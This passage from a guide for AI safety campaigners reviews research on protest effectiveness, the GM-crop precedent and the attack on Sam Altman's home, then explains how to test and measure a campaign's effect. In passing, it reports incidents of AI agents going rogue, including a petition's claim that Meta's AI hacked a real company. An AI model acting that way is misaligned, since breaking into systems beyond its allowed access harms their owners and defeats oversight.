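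That exception is disputed. *Do protests work?* rejects a different study of the same Black Lives Matter protests, because rain in the weeks before the protests began seemed to predict votes almost as well as rain during them. So researchers have had trouble isolating the effect of the one recent wave of protests that seems to have worked.

The *Protest Outcomes Literature Review* by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest, is more optimistic. It puts typical shifts in opinion and voting at 2% to 5%, though it finds the effects on policy more mixed. One critic, in a discussion of *Protest movements*, thought its conclusions were overconfident for the methods used, but partly softened that view after the researchers explained themselves. A group of 300 marchers should not expect a national shift of 2%, because the studies covered much larger protests.

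### Disruption and the radical flank effect

People say they dislike disruptive protest. In one British poll, 78% thought it hurt the protesters' cause. Yet in another survey, 69% of academic experts thought disruption could help a cause that already had high awareness and public support.

Studies of disruptive protest may be measuring different things, since the public can dislike protesters without changing its mind about the issue. In two experiments described in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), people judged disruptive climate activists more immoral than moderate ones and supported their group less. But Social Change Lab's *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* reports that support for climate policies did not fall across three YouGov surveys of about 2,000 Britons each, taken before, during and after a wave of disruption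 by the climate group Just Stop Oil.

The same difference appeared after activists from Animal Rising disrupted the Grand National, Britain's biggest horse race, in 2023. Rogers, Özden and colleagues found that the treatment of animals became more salient, but other results were mixed. According to The Ecologist's *The impact of protest*, there was some backlash at first, but it faded. Vandeweerdt's preliminary results, in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, are useful because the researchers showed people news articles chosen at random from real coverage instead of an invented protest.

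Disruption may also help groups that take no part in it. A movement's more extreme groups can raise or lower support for its moderate ones, which is called the radical flank effect. The sociologist Brent Simpson and colleagues tested this in 2022 in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants supported a moderate group more when they had also read about a group in the same movement that used extreme tactics, apparently because the moderates then looked more reasonable. Extreme demands alone did not have this effect.

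Polling around a real protest found something similar. YouGov interviewed about 1,400 people before and after Just Stop Oil repeatedly halted traffic on the motorway around London in November 2022. Their support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. A United Nations climate summit took place the same month, so the protests may not have caused all of the increase.

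Moderate groups can benefit from radical protest only if the public can tell the two apart. Most people had heard of Friends of the Earth long before Just Stop Oil existed. Few have heard of any AI safety group, and the groups' names are easy to confuse (Stop AI and Stop the AI Race, PauseAI and PauseAI US), so a blockade by one could count against the others. A blockade could also put off sympathetic engineers by keeping them out of their office.

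### The comparison with genetically modified crops

The most encouraging precedent for AI protesters is the European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops in the late 1990s. The protesters were few, and they faced a rich, well-connected industry. Some got publicity by dressing as superheroes and occupying the headquarters of the seed company Monsanto. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM crops rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Several governments banned crops that the European Union had approved, supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their products, and in 1999 the EU stopped approving new GM crops for about three years.

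Luck helped the campaigners against GM crops. Mad cow disease had made Europeans distrust official assurances about food, and the cloning of Dolly the sheep had made genetics seem sinister, although neither involved GM crops. When AI protests began in 2023, campaigners had no comparable event to point to, and almost no politicians wanted a pause. By late 2026, they could point to the Hugging Face break-in, and legislators in Britain and the United States had introduced bills to ban superintelligence.

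Other differences still weaken the comparison. A European government could ban a crop by itself, and a handful of governments could block approvals for the whole EU. A lasting pause in AI would need at least the United States, and probably China. Green parties in several governments supported the anti-GM movement, whereas no governing party wants to stop AI development. Shoppers hardly noticed when GM ingredients disappeared, but hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every week. Some activists also destroyed trial crops, which made further trials more expensive. Part of the campaign's success therefore came from crimes that AI groups are right to rule out.

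The GM campaign shows that a small protest can matter if a frightening event has just occurred and the government it targets can act alone. It is therefore a better argument for protesting to demand a national audit law than to demand a worldwide pause.

### After the attack on Sam Altman's home

The petrol bomb attack in April 2026 shows how one person's violence can harm peaceful groups. Prosecutors charged the suspect with attempted murder, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Elmore was flying to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and when she landed, reporters wanted to talk about the suspect.

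In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI said that the suspect had joined its public chat server about two years earlier, had no role in the group and had attended none of its events. It said that none of his messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. PauseAI also admitted that a moderator had started deleting his messages, as the group normally does when it bans someone, before colleagues realised that investigators might need them. Disclosing this was wise, because it would have looked like a cover-up if a reporter had found it first.

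Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of these groups, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. PauseAI replies that without peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Both could be true, but the suspect spent two years on PauseAI's server without joining a campaign, so access to a peaceful group was not enough in his case.

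Stop AI's experience is more worrying. The same man had asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and he stopped posting when the group said yes. The rule kept violent talk off the forum but did nothing about him. Five months before the attack, OpenAI had told staff to shelter in place after callers warned police that Kirchner, the Stop AI co-founder, had threatened to kill people at its offices. Kirchner had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up non-violence. Stop AI says it removed him in 2025 and remains committed to non-violence.

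Peaceful groups use several safeguards. PauseAI US vets volunteers before giving them official roles. Amnesty International (2024) requires civil disobedience to be public, non-violent and aimed at improving human rights. Extinction Rebellion's *Rebel Code* bans verbal as well as physical violence, and the group may ask anyone who breaks the code to leave. At large protests, it uses trained de-escalators, who wear white vests so people can find them.

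A group that jokes about the attack, or leaves such jokes under its posts, will also struggle to convince anyone that its rules are sincere. After the attack, Transformer found people cheering it on Instagram under their own names. In *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, PauseAI says it avoids personal attacks because they are unethical, whether or not they would work.

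None of this seems to have stopped the movement from growing. PauseAI's weekly sign-ups peaked five months later. But few people had heard of the group at the time of the attack, and a second attack by somebody with a real role in the group would probably do far more harm.

### Four questions to settle first

Suppose the librarian's group has made its calls, but the senator still won't say how she will vote on the audit bill, and some of the group's members want to hold a sit-in at her office until she does.

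*Is there a named person who can decide?* Yes, the senator has a vote in committee on 12 March. A protest outside an AI company's regional sales office would fail this test, because nobody inside can change what the company builds.

*Can that person meet the demand?* She can promise to vote for the bill. PauseAI UK's record shows the value of a limited request. In August 2025 it published a letter, signed by more than 60 politicians, that criticised Google DeepMind for not giving the government's AI Security Institute early access to a new model. A couple of months later, the company gave the institute early access to its next model. DeepMind might have done so anyway, but no march for a full pause has been followed by a result as close to its demand.

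*Is a moderate group ready to negotiate?* If a senator offers to support audits every two years, someone must be able to accept that afternoon. Ideally, this person took no part in the protest and already knows her staff. The senator gains nothing by making an offer if nobody can accept it.

*Has the group tested its commitment to non-violence?* Besides signing a code, members should practise staying calm while someone shouts at them. They should also agree who will stop a protester who loses his temper and when to call the police. A small rally is a good first test. If the stewards can't persuade an angry protester to put down an insulting sign, the group isn't ready for anything riskier.

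The librarian's group could answer yes to all four questions and still be wrong to hold a sit-in. The senator is undecided, and the nurse and the other constituents who have called her may not want to be associated with arrests. The group could instead hold a permitted rally outside the capitol on the morning of the hearing, with 40 of her voters and one sentence on every sign. That would put nearly as much pressure on her, and she could still vote yes without seeming to give in.

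## Measuring whether a campaign made a difference

Suppose the senator votes for the audit bill on 12 March. The librarian's group will want to believe that its calls and rally persuaded her, and they may have, but she may also have decided six months earlier, in the week when Jacob Coxon resigned and AI was all over the news. To know what the group achieved, we have to estimate the counterfactual, which is how she would have voted without the calls and rally.

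### When the news does the campaign's work

AI safety groups found it especially hard to measure their campaigns' effects in 2026, because alarming events were changing opinion and participation at the same time. In the week of Coxon's warning, when 681 people volunteered for PauseAI, the group also held protests in Paris, London and Berlin, according to Formosa Deportiva. Some of the 681 may have joined because of a protest, but we can't tell how many from the total.

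PauseAI could make a fair estimate of its protests' effect on sign-ups if it knows where its volunteers live. People in Madrid and Rome read much the same news as people in the three protest cities but had no protest to go to. If sign-ups rose tenfold in Madrid and Rome and elevenfold in the protest cities, the news caused nearly all of the increase.

The same tactic can also get a very different response from one month to the next. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British branch, handed out leaflets outside a London tube station that autumn and called it the easiest flyering his group had ever done. If he had been testing a new leaflet that day, he would probably have credited the leaflet for the good response.

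AI was already becoming more important to voters before the summer. In early 2026, David Shor's polling firm, Blue Rose Research, ranked it 29th of 39 issues by importance to voters and found that it had gained more in the past year than any other issue (*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, 2026). By the start of October, when Zvi relayed Shor's update, it had climbed to 22nd. A group that began work in February and polled its town in October would have found a large increase even if it had done nothing over the summer.

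It would also have had to choose its question carefully, because asking voters whether AI is dangerous can suggest more progress than asking whether it affects their vote. In Shor's update, 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. But Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) found that 44% of registered voters considered AI very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy, which put AI 11th of 16 issues. Shor used a different list of issues, so a group that wants to track how important AI is to voters should use the same pollster and question each time.

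Lawmakers also follow the news. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the Hugging Face break-in dominated the Senate hearing on rogue AI on 30 September. Any group that had briefed the subcommittee's staff in August would have been tempted to count the hearing as its success.

Petitions have the same problem. WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) asks the European Union to lead efforts towards a temporary pause. It supports this by saying that Meta's AI hacked a real company, the third such incident in a few weeks. The signatures therefore reflect the incidents as well as WeMove's skill at writing petitions.

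The campaigns can still be useful because they give frightened people something to join. But PauseAI can claim more credit for what it did with its 681 volunteers than for recruiting them. It could check what share of them had completed a task a month after joining, and compare that with the share among people who joined in a quiet week.

### Planning a fair test

1. *Write down the outcome before starting.* "More support for audits" is too vague, because something will always have gone up. "The share of signers who ring the senator's office by 5 March" is clear enough. Put it in a dated email to someone outside the group.

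2. *Choose a comparison.* This could be signers who get a different request, or districts that get no calls. Last month's figures are a poor comparison when the news is changing as fast as it did in September.

3. *Let chance decide who gets what.* Give each name on the list a random number in a spreadsheet, sort by it, and take the top half. Volunteers shouldn't choose, because they will pick the people who seem friendly. Groups often object that this means ignoring districts they care about, but few can reach every district anyway. If a group can afford calls in 10 of the 20 districts that matter to it equally, drawing lots costs it nothing.

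4. *Count the same thing in both groups.* Include everyone on the list, even those who never picked up the phone. Keep the wording of questions identical as well. In Blue Rose Research's slides, 18% of Americans were optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society, while 44% were optimistic about its future development. A group that asked one question before its campaign and the other afterwards could "discover" a huge change.

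5. *Publish the result even if nothing happened.* Suppose ten groups each test a message that has no effect. At the usual 5% significance level, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them will find an effect by luck. If only that group publishes, everyone else will copy a useless message.

Even a well-run test can underestimate a tactic if its effects spread to the comparison group. ControlAI's supporters in Parliament introduced their colleagues to the campaign, so in a trial there, some lawmakers in the comparison group would soon have been persuaded too.

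### How many people a test needs

Suppose a group wants to know whether leaflets raise support for an audit bill from 50% to 55%. It plans to give leaflets to a random half of a town's households and survey people in both halves. The number of answers it needs from each half is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.50 and p₂ is 0.55. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, which means the test will give a false positive one time in 20 if the leaflets do nothing. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, which means the test will detect the effect four times in five if the leaflets add five points.

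The first bracket comes to 7.84, the second to 0.4975 and the divisor to 0.0025, so n is about 1,560. Most calculators use a more exact formula that gives a slightly higher number, so a sensible target is about 1,570 per group, or 3,140 people altogether. If one person in 20 answers a telephone survey, volunteers would have to ring almost 63,000 people.

Smaller effects require much larger samples. To detect a rise from 50% to 52.5%, the group would need about 6,270 people in each half, four times as many as it would need to detect a rise to 55%. So a local group can't learn much about public opinion by surveying 100 people before and after an event.

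The sample size that matters is the number of randomly assigned units. If a campaign randomly chooses 5 of 10 districts to receive advertising and surveys 3,000 people, it is still comparing only 10 districts, and one unusual district can ruin the comparison.

There are even fewer legislators to study. Michigan has 148, and if half would have supported a bill anyway, an experiment that contacted half of the legislators could reliably detect only an effect of about 22 percentage points or more. Bergan and Cole found that phone calls had an effect of 12 points. Researchers can detect smaller effects by accounting for each legislator's party and past votes, but the Michigan result is still less certain than it sounds, and someone should repeat the experiment.

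### What 20 volunteers can test

A small group should test its own requests, because the effects can be large and testing is free. Suppose 20 volunteers each text 20 people who signed a petition at a stall and ask them to ring the senator. Half of the recipients get a standard message, and the other half get one that mentions what they said at the stall. With 200 people per version, the group has an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the reply rate from 10% to 20%. Doubling the rate is a realistic hope, since personal requests did at least that well in Han's experiments.

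Each volunteer should send ten messages of each kind. If ten volunteers sent only the standard message and the other ten sent only the personal one, a difference in results might only mean that one group of volunteers was more persuasive.

If 20 people reply to one version and 40 to the other, luck is an unlikely explanation. If 20 and 28 reply, luck could easily explain the difference, and the group should send the same two versions to its next list and add the results together. It shouldn't bother testing tiny changes, such as a different greeting, because detecting a rise in the reply rate from 10% to 12% would take about 3,800 people per version.

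Replies are easy to count, but the group wants phone calls. It should therefore ask people to text back after they call, and check whether the version that gets more replies also leads to more calls. It could use the same design to compare phone invitations with emailed ones, or to test whether asking for a large commitment first brings in more helpers.

### When nobody can draw lots

A campaign that has to start where it has staff, or that has only one target, can still measure its effect in better ways than a before-and-after comparison.

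If organizers start a campaign in different places at different times, they can check whether each place changes after the campaign starts there. In an invented example, three towns get local teams in June, August and October respectively, and their representatives' offices count calls about AI.

| Town | Team starts | May | June | July | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
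| A | June | 2 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 30 | 18 |
| B | August | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 31 | 19 |
| C | October | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 22 | 17 |

Towns A and B each gained seven calls in the month their team started. All three towns gained about 20 in September, which must be because of the news. Town C's team probably added about seven calls as well. Calls there fell from 22 to 17 when the team started, but they fell by 12 in each of the other two towns that month as the news faded. If staff choose the keenest towns first, those towns might have improved anyway, so drawing lots for the order is worthwhile even when every town will eventually get a team.

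A group that campaigns in only one place can compare it with a similar place where it didn't campaign. The two places need to be alike politically. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that between 2023 and 2026, the share of American liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. A group that campaigned in a liberal city during those years and compared it with a conservative county could find an effect of up to 20 points without persuading anyone.

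The best way to tell whether a campaign changed a single decision, such as one senator's vote, is to use documents and interviews to trace how the decision came about. Political scientists call this process tracing. Two campaigns against data centres show why it matters, because both would count as wins if we only counted moratoriums. Irish campaigners united around a moratorium bill, and Ireland got a moratorium in 2021. But Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026) explains that the grid operator imposed it without a vote because it feared blackouts. The moratorium lapsed in December 2025. Campaigners in the Dutch town of Zeewolde won over the national parliament, which wrote their victory into law.

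In January, the librarian can ask the senator's staffer how the senator is leaning and write down the answer. After the vote, the librarian should ask the staffer again, and also ask someone with no reason to flatter the group, such as a lobbyist who opposed the bill. Politicians like to say that their constituents persuaded them, so it is better to ask "When did the senator decide, and what had just happened?" than "Did our calls help?"

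### How audits got into Illinois law

In May 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, which requires outside audits of the most advanced AI developers. The law is a good case for tracing because it passed before the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation, so neither event can have caused it.

Three other explanations are plausible. Illinois may have copied other states, the AI industry may have stopped resisting, or campaigners may have persuaded legislators.

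Zvi's *AI #170* describes SB 315 as a variation on the California and New York safety laws with an added requirement for third-party audits. Copying explains most of the text, but not the audit requirement, because neither of those laws had one. It is therefore more useful to ask who got that requirement into the law and kept it there than to ask who passed the law.

Industry consent probably helped. OpenAI had endorsed the bill about two weeks earlier, according to Zvi's *AI #168*. The audits were also fairly easy for a company to accept, since they check only whether it follows its own safety framework. But companies sometimes endorse a bill because they expect it to pass. If campaigners had already won over enough legislators, the endorsement was partly a result of the campaign.

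Documents could distinguish between these possibilities where the timeline can't. An investigator would find the first draft containing the audit clause and ask the sponsor who had suggested it. If the wording matched a memo an advocacy group had sent a month earlier, that would be strong evidence of the group's influence. Illinois also lets members of the public file slips for or against a bill before a committee hears it. A surge of slips before undecided legislators took a position would suggest that public pressure mattered, while a handful from professional lobbyists would be evidence against it.

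Until those interviews are done, a reasonable guess is that a few experts or staffers supplied the audit clause and that OpenAI's support made it easier to keep. Very few voters have heard of third-party audits. The guess would be wrong if legislators remembered getting many calls from voters about the clause.

Defeats also need to be traced to their causes. Americans for Responsible Innovation's advertisements against Lori Trahan, for example, can have made little difference to the chances of the federal bill she helped to draft, because both parties' leaders were already against it. A day after the draft came out in June, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a win before the midterms and that Republican leaders were sceptical too. If the bill dies, both friends and critics of the group may still say that the advertisements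 killed it.

Advocates might still have changed the bill's contents. A Trahan aide told Transformer that, unlike the draft, the version her office introduced would force companies to do whatever auditors considered necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. Comparing the draft with later versions and asking who requested each change could show what advocates gained or lost.

### Misleading measures and better ones

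Campaigns tend to report whatever is easiest to count. Most of these numbers are worth keeping, but each needs to be paired with a measure more closely tied to a decision.

| Measure | How it misleads | Better measure |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | A few keen people may send most of them, often to lawmakers who already agree | Number of different constituents who contacted an undecided lawmaker, and what she did next |
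| Video views | Many viewers leave within seconds, and few are asked to do anything | Share of viewers who acted through a link used only in that video |
| Signatures | Signers may live anywhere and never do anything else | Signers in the target's district who took another step within a month |
| New sign-ups | They jump when AI is in the news | Share who completed a task within a month, compared with people who joined in a quiet week |
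| Size of a march | It depends on who counts and when | A headcount at a fixed time, and the share of marchers who came to a later meeting |
| Meetings with lawmakers | Sympathetic lawmakers are the likeliest to accept | Public commitments from a list of targets chosen in advance, including those who refused to meet |
| Op-eds published | Perhaps nobody in the district read them | Page views from the district, and calls that mention the piece |

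A group of 20 doesn't need all seven measures. It can pick the two closest to the decision it wants and record them every Friday, along with any big AI news from that week. Someone other than the organiser should do the counting, because it is hard to count strictly when everyone will congratulate you if the number goes up.
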